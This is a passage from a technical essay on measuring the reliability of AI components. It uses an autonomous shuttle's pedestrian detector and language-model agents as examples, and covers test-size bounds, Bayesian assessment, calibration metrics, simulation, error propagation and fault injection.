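Dong and colleagues estimate the proportion of inputs in a cell that the component gets wrong, which is the useful quantity for natural variation. They assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, though they would prefer to use the real distribution of conditions such as lighting. Much research on robustness instead tries to establish whether the component gets any input in a cell wrong. If the detector gets one variation in a billion wrong, that variation adds almost nothing to λ, but an attacker who finds it can reproduce it at will.

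An attacker chooses the demand, so an operational profile based on past use cannot supply its probability. Engineers can estimate from the shuttle's logs how often it rains at night, but not how often someone will wear a printed pattern designed to suppress the detector's box. The figure of 0.00086 therefore holds only if nobody is trying to deceive the detector, and resistance to attack needs its own requirement and tests. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their measurements, and Herd and colleagues say that their guarantees do not cover adversarial conditions missing from the design domain.

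Making a component harder to attack can make it worse in ordinary use. When Dong and colleagues trained a ground robot's sign detector on adversarial examples, its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a drop this large may reduce overall reliability.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

Standard detection scores weight all errors equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing one 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

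They weight a missed object by the hardest braking it would require. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

```
a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))
```

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. Take the shuttle at 15 kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a person standing in its path. If the detector first reports the person at 20 metres, the shuttle needs to brake at about 0.5 metres per second squared. At 3 metres it needs about 5, which is hard braking. For a phantom object, Kaul and colleagues instead add up the speed the vehicle would lose unnecessarily. One phantom lasted 19 seconds and would have cost 7.2 metres per second.

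On two driving datasets, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. The researchers recommend using the scores to find the errors most worth studying, but say the scores cannot replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it detects.

A planner can also supply the weights. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) run a learned planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. Each run gives a probability distribution over the vehicle's positions in the next few seconds. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how far one departs from the other, and a perfect detector scores zero. When this score and the standard ones gave conflicting results for a scene, people's judgments matched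 the planner-based score 79 percent of the time.

*Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that such scores may vary drastically with the choice of planner and its training data. There is also some evidence that they predict driving performance less well than expected. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into a simulated driving system and compared their offline scores with how well the system drove. The better of two planner-based scores had a correlation of 0.78 with overall driving performance and 0.77 with the number of collisions. A conventional score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.91.

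The planner may still matter, because Schreier and colleagues used only one, and their planner-based scores measured the distance between planned paths, not Philion's divergence. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with overall driving performance. It seems best to use planner-based weights to sort errors, and to check any ranking of detectors in a full driving test. The shuttle's definition of a miss already includes a simple weighting of this kind, since a detection counts only if it comes in time to brake.

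### Consistency and confidence

Agents built on language models often respond differently to the same input, so a single run per task says little about what a user will get next time. The study by Rabanser and colleagues mentioned earlier measures this variation, along with how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Four of its twelve metrics are especially relevant here:

```
Outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
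Prompt robustness   = min(accuracy on paraphrases / original accuracy, 1)
Calibration         = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|
Discrimination      = share of success–failure pairs in which
                      the success had the higher confidence
```

In the first formula, p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent equally likely to succeed or fail on each run would average 0.2 over five runs, rather than 0.

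To measure calibration, we group the N results by similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group b. We weight each gap by the group's share of the results, n_b/N, and subtract the sum from one. An agent that always states 90 percent confidence and succeeds 55 percent of the time therefore scores 0.65. Discrimination is a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. An agent that always states 70 percent confidence and succeeds 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

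Average calibration can also mislead. Suppose a detector assigns 90 percent confidence to every box, and 1 percent of its boxes come from night rain. If 90.5 percent of boxes are correct in ordinary conditions and 40 percent in night rain, the detector looks almost perfectly calibrated overall. But a planner that relied on that confidence in night rain would be using boxes that are wrong 60 percent of the time.

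#### The experiment

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and May 2026. The general assistant benchmark, GAIA, supplied 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The airline benchmark, τ-bench, supplied 26 tasks in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, keeping the setting that controls randomness at zero wherever the provider allowed it. They also produced five paraphrases of each task, with typing errors and abbreviations. In further tests, they made tool calls fail with 20 percent probability and changed the data format. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

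#### The results

The inconsistency already described affected all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Most still performed well when tool calls failed or formats changed. Rephrasing the instructions caused more problems, particularly on the general assistant tasks, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different web search.

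Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although all the agents were still overconfident on the airline tasks. Newer models also showed better discrimination on those tasks, but most models' confidence still identified correct results only about as well as chance. On the general assistant tasks, discrimination stagnated or declined. An operator who wants to send only doubtful cases to a person would therefore get less help from these agents than their calibration scores suggest.

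#### Faulty answer keys

The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier audit found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy and predictability, especially calibration, were significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. An agent that solves a task with justified confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent wrongly marked as failing a task five times out of five still gets a perfect consistency score.

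Label errors matter even more when the failure rate is small. By day, the shuttle's detector misses 2 people in 10,000. If annotators had marked a person where there was none in 10 of every 10,000 test encounters, the measured miss rate would be about 12 in 10,000, six times the true rate.

#### Limits, and whether capability makes the metrics redundant

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and one agent design for each. A language model judged violations of safety rules, which introduces its own errors. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. The overall score excludes safety so that rare, severe failures do not disappear in an average. Setting randomness to zero may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at settings that maximise accuracy. None of these scores is a probability of failure on demand, which would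 require an operational profile.

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which an operator can identify and block, while the other fails on different tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a separate measurement would be unnecessary for an agent that is always right, but they point out that current agents are far from that on realistic benchmarks, and that researchers keep making the benchmarks harder.

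Under the formula for consistency, the room for such differences shrinks as accuracy rises. At 60 percent accuracy, consistency can lie anywhere from 0.04 to 1, but it must be at least 0.64 at 90 percent accuracy and at least 0.96 at 99 percent. The objection therefore becomes stronger as an agent masters a particular job, and harder benchmarks don't answer it for an operator whose job stays the same. But accuracy on one wording of a task does not guarantee accuracy on another, and the failure rate at 99 percent accuracy is still ten times a budget of 1 failure in 1,000. Discrimination also remains worth measuring, because an agent that fails once in a hundred tasks is much easier to supervise if its confidence drops on the task it gets wrong.

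## Deciding how much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose testers record 500 encounters and the shuttle's detector finds every person in time. A detector that missed 1 person in 200, five times the allowed rate, would have an 8 percent chance of producing the same record. The testers need enough encounters to make it unlikely that such a detector would pass.

### The zero-failure bound

If a component fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, it gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose n so that a component right at the limit would pass only 5 percent of the time:

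```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

The detector's budget of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires 2,995 encounters without a miss. The target for the whole shuttle, 1 in 1,000,000, requires about 3.0 million, which is thirty years of use at this site.

The 95 percent confidence means that a detector worse than the budget would fail the test at least 95 percent of the time. It isn't the probability that a passing detector meets the budget, which also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test.

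The encounters must be drawn at random from the operational profile, so only about 30 of the 2,995 will be in night rain. A detector that misses 1 person in 20 in those conditions has a 21 percent chance of detecting the person in all 30. A separate claim of 1 miss in 1,000 for night rain would need 2,995 encounters in night rain, and the site has about 1,000 a year.

The test also rejects most detectors whose miss rate is only just within budget. The retrained detector, for example, misses 86 people in 100,000 and has only an 8 percent chance of passing. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to miss no more than about 1 person in 28,000.

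### What one failure costs

A test plan can allow for one failure. The chance of seeing either no failures or exactly one must then be 5 percent at the limit:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ + n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05
```

For the detector, n rises from 2,995 to 4,742. For the whole shuttle it rises to about 4.7 million, or 47 years.

The testers have to choose between these plans in advance. If they plan for 2,995 encounters, see one miss and then extend the test to 4,742, they give the detector two chances to pass. The risk of accepting a detector whose miss rate is right at the limit rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

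Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that after a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. In one of their examples, the software must have a 99 percent chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. An assessor who starts out treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if there is one failure. Restarting after the fix would take at most 9,204 in total, and far fewer if the failure came early.

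### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for t hours without failing. An observer who knows nothing else about it can give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Civil aircraft must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. The observer would need to see a program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing before giving it even a 50 percent chance of running that long again. The requirement is not absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years.

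Other kinds of evidence, such as a good track record or long debugging, give only limited support to a reliability claim. If a development method has met its target on all n earlier products, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next product will also meet the target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the next product still has a 1 in 7 chance of missing the target. Debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

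In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would wait 10 billion hours to see a single failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years. They also extrapolated the trend from a program from which researchers had removed six bugs. They estimated that the program would need 23 bugs removed to reach that failure rate, and that the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

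These arguments limit what testing can demonstrate, not how reliable a system can be, and the limit varies between systems. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the figures of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that other authors attribute to them. The feasible claim depends on the system, the other evidence and how much testing somebody can pay for. The reliability target for the shuttle's detector is well within reach of testing, but the target for the whole shuttle is not, so its designers want to split that target between two channels.

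### Driverless mileage as evidence

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Their benchmark was the record of US drivers in 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculated the miles needed at 95 percent confidence:

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
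|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show before release, by test driving alone, that their cars caused few enough deaths and injuries.

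The assumption of 100 cars now looks dated. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion among safety engineers, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026 (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*). At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 42 years.

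Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than the benchmark predicts for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. The mileage exceeds every figure in the table's injury column, and the reduction is far larger than 20 percent, so the evidence on injuries is strong.

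Counts of more serious crashes are small. Over the 220 million miles to the end of March, Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Alvarez gives the difference as 45 crashes, so Waymo's cars must have had about 3, compared with about 48 predicted by the benchmark. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82 and 99 percent.

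The 270 million miles are too few to measure a modest difference in death rates, since only about three deaths would be expected over that distance at the 2013 human rate. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure requires a record with no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's comparison also combines fatal crashes with serious-injury ones.

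The results also cover only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). The total combines every software version that drove during the period. Waymo gathered these miles by running driverless cars on public roads, so they could not have informed the decision to start doing so. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release therefore still stands. Crash figures also describe the whole vehicle, so they might not reveal a weak detector if a cautious planner compensates for it.

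### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor usually knows something about a component before the test, such as how similar components performed. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors can rarely justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial judgement and assumes the worst about the rest. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe its basic form, which would work like this for the shuttle's detector:

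1. The assessor picks a goal ε that is stricter than the required bound b, and states the probability θ that the detector meets it. Here b is 1 in 1,000, ε is 1 in 10,000 and θ is 0.7.
2. Many prior distributions fit this judgement, and the method uses the least favourable. It puts the whole 0.7 at exactly 1 in 10,000, because those are the detectors least likely to pass the test among all that meet the goal. It puts the other 0.3 just above 1 in 1,000, because those are the unfit detectors most likely to pass.
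3. After n encounters without a miss, Bayes' theorem gives the lowest confidence that the assessor can justifiably have in the bound:

```
confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]
```

After 2,995 encounters, this is 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.015), or 97.2 percent. Unlike the earlier 95 percent, this is a probability that the detector meets its budget, if the assessor's 0.7 is justified.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on that number. An assessor who starts at 0.7 reaches 95 percent confidence after 2,329 encounters. One who starts at 0.9 needs only 830, and one who starts at 0.1 needs 5,710. A claim based on 830 encounters therefore rests mostly on the evidence for starting at 0.9, and a reviewer should spend more time on that evidence than on the test.

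The method also doesn't make the target for the whole shuttle practical to test. With a prior confidence (θ) of 0.7 that the shuttle meets a goal of 1 failure in 10 million encounters, it still takes 2.3 million encounters, or 23 years, to reach 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1 million.

### When more successful tests lower confidence

All these calculations assume that encounters are independent. The site produces 2,995 encounters in eleven days, but if those days fall in a dry June, most will involve the same staff in the same summer clothes. The detector's successes would then have a common cause and be weak evidence of its reliability in November.

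Salako and Zhao model this with the probability of failure on a demand and the probability that a failure is followed by another. When the second probability is larger than the first, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first outcome. In another paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they point out that in that case a system that fails on slightly more than 1 in 10,000 demands could pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999.

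An assessor who isn't sure whether the tests are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. The table applies Salako and Zhao's worst case to the detector, with the same prior judgement as before. The last column adds a 1 percent probability that the outcomes cluster.

| Encounters without a miss | Confidence, tests independent | Confidence, 1 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
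| 2,995 | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| 5,500 | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 96.3% |
| 30,000 | above 99.9% | 77.7% |
| 50,000 | above 99.9% | 32.1% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at around 5,500 encounters and then falls towards zero, because a long perfect record becomes implausible even for a good detector. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000 should miss about five in 50,000 encounters. But tests that are easier than real use, or a fault in how testers record misses, would explain a perfect record of any length.

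The fall is so steep partly because the worst case assumes that every good detector only just meets the goal. Confidence would fall later if an assessor could justify some probability that the detector is much better. But Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually falls to zero for any smooth prior distribution, however small the doubt. The exception is a system that might have no faults, for which confidence instead levels off, at 98.6 percent with these numbers. They consider a fault-free system plausible for simple nuclear protection but not for driving software that relies on machine learning.

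A few failures can help, because an isolated miss among many successes shows that the outcomes do not simply repeat and that the testers can notice a miss. Confidence can then approach certainty, although this takes many more successful encounters. If the initial doubt about clustering was at least as large as the initial confidence in the goal, confidence stays at zero.

The shuttle's team should spread the test over the year. They can also add recorded encounters that the detector is known to miss, to check that the scoring procedure records the misses. A long perfect record is a good reason to make this check before running more tests.

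### Simulating rare failures

Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes feasible when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time. This does not help with flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. Their paper leaves out slower systems because engineers do not usually class them as real-time systems. The shuttle meets a pedestrian about once every five minutes, so a simulator that took one second per encounter would run much faster than real time and could complete 3 million encounters in 35 days.

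Importance sampling reduces the number of runs further. The engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for this:

```
estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ I(x) × p(x)/q(x)
```

N is the number of runs, I(x) is 1 if run x ends in failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is how likely the encounter is in actual use, and q(x) is how likely it is in the simulation.

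Suppose missed stops happen only when a person steps out from behind a vehicle into low sun. Such encounters make up 1 in 10,000, and the shuttle fails to stop in 1 in 100 of them, so the overall rate is 1 in 1,000,000 encounters. If the engineers simulate only these encounters, 30,000 runs produce about 300 failures. Weighting each failure by 1/10,000 gives the overall rate to within about 12 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ordinary simulation would need 300 million runs for the same precision.

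The reduction in testing depends on knowing where the failures are. If the shuttle also missed people with ladders, at the same overall rate, the true rate would be twice the estimate, and the engineers could not tell from the 30,000 runs. They therefore need to keep sampling ordinary encounters. A single failure there can change the estimate a great deal because it has a large weight. The figure of 1 in 10,000 must also come from the site's logs, and any error in it carries directly into the result.

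Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the pedestrian's speed and the noise in the sensor readings, and adjusts them at each step. It scores higher when the shuttle comes closer to hitting someone and when the disturbances are likely ones, so over many runs it tends to find the shuttle's most probable failures. This gives the engineers a set of failure scenarios rather than a failure rate, and they can use the scenarios to decide which conditions to oversample. If the search finds no failures, the shuttle may be safe, or the algorithm may have missed them.

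#### The gap between simulation and road

In their review, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubts now concern the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each output is correct. For a learned detector, another doubt is whether simulated images resemble real ones. Rendered people may be easier or harder to detect than real people, and the simulator will leave out any objects its designers didn't think of, such as ladders.

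Engineers can measure part of this gap by reconstructing logged encounters in the simulator and comparing the real and simulated distances at which the detector first reports the person. That could reveal a general bias but would probably not reveal a rare omission. Suppose the simulator lacks a kind of encounter that makes up 1 in 100,000 real ones, and the shuttle fails in half of them. Those encounters alone would make the shuttle's failure rate five times its target, but a comparison based on 3,000 real encounters would have a 3 percent chance of including one. Ruling out such omissions this way would take hundreds of thousands of real encounters, so simulation reduces the need for real testing but does not remove it.

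### Changed software, changed conditions and adversaries

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that confidence in a fix seems to require a long period of operation without a failure caused by it. This is a bigger problem for learned components, because retraining the detector on images of ladders changes the same numbers it uses to find everyone else. A strict assessor would ask for another 2,995 encounters after every retraining.

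The result also holds only for the conditions of the test. According to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody could yet use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. The shuttle's testers can reweight their separate miss rates if night rain becomes more common, but they have no rate for a situation that never occurred in the test, such as snow.

The zero-failure bound does not cover adversaries, because they choose the demands themselves. A detector that has passed 3 million encounters without a miss may still miss everyone who wears a pattern designed to defeat it.

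## Tracing how errors spread between components

Testing the whole shuttle gives a failure rate but does not explain how an error in the detector becomes a missed stop, which depends mostly on how the downstream components handle the error. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, call an error primary if it arises in the component itself and propagated if wrong input from an upstream component triggers it. The detector makes a primary error if it misses a person in a sharp image, and a propagated error if it misses the person because the camera delivered a noisy image.

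### Absorbed, amplified, delayed and fed back

Suppose the shuttle's camera takes ten images a second. The tracker drops a person after five consecutive images without a box, and needs three consecutive boxes to start a new track. If the detector misses someone in ten scattered images, the tracker keeps following that person. If the ten misses are consecutive, the tracker drops the person at the fifth image and starts a new track at the thirteenth. The planner therefore computes a path without that person for 0.8 seconds, during which a shuttle moving at 15 kilometres an hour covers 3.3 metres.

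The tracker can also amplify an error. It calculates speed from the change in position between images, so a box that is 0.3 metres out in a single image produces a speed error of 3 metres a second, which is faster than most people walk. The planner may then predict that a person will have left the path by the time the shuttle arrives. Averaging the speed over several images shrinks this error but also makes the tracker slower to detect when someone starts to run.

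Stored data can delay the effect of an error by months. If the maintenance assistant saves a wrong torque value to its memory in March and retrieves it in June, an engineer who checks only the June logs will find that every step worked as designed.

In a feedback loop, an error returns to the component that produced it. Suppose the detector saves computing time by processing only the parts of the image where the tracker predicts people will be. Once the tracker has dropped a person, the detector stops processing that area and cannot produce the boxes that would restart the track. Scanning three consecutive images in full every second would break the loop by giving the tracker the three boxes in a row that it needs.

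Components can also affect each other without exchanging any data. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a smart home in which a heater, a ceiling fan and a window opener have separate controllers but act on the same air. In the shuttle, braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there tips the camera forward, which changes the images the detector receives next. A diagram of the software's data flows would not show this effect.

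### Why improving one component can make the system worse

In conventional software, correcting a component should never make the system's results less correct. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a tax program, where correcting the income module can at most expose mistakes already present in other modules. This reasoning relies on complete specifications, which learned components lack, and a downstream model may learn to compensate for the usual mistakes of the model before it. In one image-captioning system that Kästner and colleagues discuss, correcting the object detector's output made a caption worse.

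Suppose the shuttle's old detector draws boxes 10 percent too tall, which makes people seem closer than they are. A second learned module estimates distance from box height. Its developers trained it on that detector's output, so it learned to correct for the extra height. The team then retrains the detector, and the new boxes fit perfectly. The distance module still applies its correction, so it overestimates every distance by 10 percent. If the shuttle should start braking when a person is 3 metres away, it starts at 2.7 metres.

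Engineers call this dependence entanglement. Retraining the distance module on the new boxes would solve the immediate problem, but the planner may be tuned to the old distances. Defining what a box must enclose and holding both modules to that definition would help, but only with the properties that someone thought to define. After retraining a detector, the team should therefore run logged encounters through the whole camera channel with both the old and new versions and compare the braking points. The 2,995 encounters that a strict assessor would require after retraining must also test the whole channel, because testing the detector alone would show only the improvement.

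Kästner and colleagues don't think the problem is entirely new. They describe two blog plug-ins, one that replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but if the smiley plug-in runs first, it garbles the weather tag. A programmer who knows about both can fix their order. Conflicts between learned components are harder to find, because nobody wrote down the distance module's assumptions about boxes.

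### Injecting errors on purpose

Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. With fault injection, engineers corrupt the data at an interface deliberately and observe what happens downstream. For the shuttle, the procedure would be:

1. **Choose an interface**, such as the link from the detector to the tracker.
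2. **Specify the error.** *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes an injection by its target boundary, the condition that activates it and the operation it performs. Here, the injector deletes a person's box for a set number of images once the person is within 15 metres.
3. **Run the same simulated encounter with and without the error.** Everything else must be identical, including the random numbers. A tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records aligned traces of both runs for language-model systems, but leaves users to compare them by hand.
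4. **Log every downstream error with its time**: dropped tracks, wrong speeds, late braking.
5. **Repeat across conditions**, varying the length of the gap, the distance, the shuttle's speed and the light.

The injected errors must follow the pattern of real ones as well as their average rate. The real detector may miss a worker with a ladder in every image. If the injector instead deletes each box independently with a probability of 5 percent, the chance of five deletions in a row starting from any given image is about 1 in 3 million, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the tracker can handle almost all of the detector's misses. They should therefore take the lengths of the gaps from logged encounters.

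Fault injection measures how often the system fails when a given error occurs. Multiplying this by how often the error occurs gives the rate of failures from that error. If a gap of five or more images occurs in 1 of 2,000 encounters, and 1 in 10 such gaps makes the camera channel brake too late, these gaps cause late braking in 1 of 20,000 encounters. That would use up 5 percent of the channel's budget.

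### Modelling propagation as a rate

Pan, Zhang and colleagues use data from fault injection to estimate how strongly errors in one module raise the error rate of the next. Their model extends one they published in 2024. The downstream module's error rate at time t is

```
λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α × exp(−β × (t − tⱼ))
```

Here λ₀ is the module's rate of primary errors, assumed constant. The sum runs over all earlier upstream errors, at times tⱼ. Each immediately raises the downstream rate by α, and the increase then decays at rate β. Every connected pair of modules has its own α and β.

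Suppose the shuttle's tracker makes 2 primary errors an hour, α is 0.5 per second and β is 2 per second. Each detector error then triggers α/β, or 0.25, tracker errors on average. If the detector makes 40 errors an hour, the tracker makes 10 propagated errors in addition to its 2 primary ones, so eliminating the primary errors would remove only 2 of the 12.

Logs do not record which errors were propagated, so the method estimates this along with the parameters. It calculates the probability that each downstream error was propagated, uses these probabilities to update λ₀, α and β, and repeats both steps until the values settle. With the figures above, a tracker error half a second after a single detector error is 99.7 percent likely to have been propagated. If the tracker error occurs four seconds after the detector error, the probability is 23 percent.

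Comparing every downstream error with every earlier upstream one takes a long time on a large log, so the researchers cut the log into windows and ignore propagation between them. They tested this on artificial data with a true α of 0.3. With 100 windows the average estimate was still 0.28, but with 500 it fell to 0.25, because the method counted errors that had spread across a boundary as primary. (The paper scales α in two ways. In the formula above, an upstream error triggers α/β downstream errors on average, while in the test on artificial data it triggers α.)

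#### The simulated car

The researchers then simulated a car in which one module detects objects in camera images and another detects them in lidar data. Both feed a module that works out where the objects are. An injector made the two detectors miss objects with probabilities based on published results for bad weather: 40 percent for the camera and 25 percent for the lidar in snow, 55 and 50 percent in rain, and 60 percent for both in fog. Four scenarios had clear weather, snow, rain or fog for the whole 200 seconds. In three others, snow, rain or fog came only between 50 and 100 seconds and after 150 seconds. The researchers ran each scenario 30 times, recording data 20 times a second.

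They fitted the propagation model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of location errors in the last 20. They compared it with a constant error rate and two standard software-reliability models whose rate depends only on time. All three treat each module's errors as independent of the others'. The propagation model predicted clearly better than these under intermittent weather and about equally well under constant weather. Pan, Hong and Xie report that the 2024 model also did better than models that assume independence.

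This is good evidence that upstream errors help to predict downstream ones when conditions change, but the baseline was easy to beat. A constant rate fitted to 180 seconds averages over calm and stormy periods, so it will predict too few errors for a final 20 seconds of storm. A rate that switched with the weather would have been harder to beat. The study also does not trace how the location errors affect the planner or the brakes.

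The model's assumptions limit where engineers can use it. It assumes that errors reach a stage only from the one immediately before it, so it leaves out feedback. It also assumes a constant rate of primary errors, which Pan, Zhang and colleagues justify by the strict standards that car makers must meet, but a detector that misses more people at dusk doesn't have a constant rate. In field data, fog that disturbs two modules directly would look like propagation from one to the other. Injecting errors avoids this confusion because the engineers choose when the upstream errors happen. The researchers name validation on real operating data as the next step.

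### Faults in agent systems

Engineers have also begun to inject faults into systems of language-model agents. The practice comes from chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to Netflix, where engineers deliberately caused failures in their own production systems. AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, intercepts the model's replies before they reach the agent. It can replace a reply with a server error, delay it until it times out, delete its contents, cut it to 30 percent of its length, garble its characters or change its format. It can inject the fault once, on every call, on the first three calls, or at random on 30 percent of calls.

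The table gives the average fall in the share of programming problems solved on the HumanEval benchmark. Each range covers four underlying language models.

| System | How the agents work together | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | In a pipeline | 46–49 |
| MAD | By debating | 18–24 |
| EvoMAC | By revising their solutions repeatedly | 18–24 |
| AutoGen | In conversation | 15–21 |

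The project's website concludes that a system's architecture, not the underlying model, determines its robustness, and it reports that the systems rank in the same order with all four models. The figures support this only for MapCoder, which came last every time. The order of the other three systems changed from model to model. It makes sense that a pipeline like MapCoder would do badly, since each step depends on the one before and no later step checks the earlier work.

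Truncated replies caused the largest fall in scores, larger than more obvious faults such as server errors. Agents usually notice a server error and try again, but a truncated reply can look complete, so the next agent works from it. Attempts to diagnose truncation from the results were right only 4.3 percent of the time. For the maintenance assistant, this suggests attaching an item count or an end marker to every message, so that the next step can reject an incomplete procedure.

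These averages weight every fault configuration equally, however often it occurs in practice. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by basing its mix of faults on 57,240 public discussions of problems and code changes. It covers tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software. In 1,350 runs, the larger of two models did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. Some evidence suggested that error handling in the surrounding software mattered more than model size. However, public reports probably over-represent faults that users notice and so under-represent truncation, which is dangerous because users often don't notice it.

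The layout of a system also affects which errors spread. According to Pan, Hong and Xie, a chain of agents loses evidence through repeated summaries, a central coordinator can become a single point of failure, and agents that all talk to each other can reinforce a false consensus. They note that nobody has collected field records that would let engineers estimate propagation rates for agents in actual use.

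### Compounding over long chains

The maintenance assistant may need 20 steps of searching, reading and comparing to answer one question. If errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, an assistant that gets each step right 99 percent of the time answers correctly with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. To answer correctly 99 percent of the time, it could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

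A checker after each step can help a great deal or hardly at all:

| Checker | Errors per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 82% |
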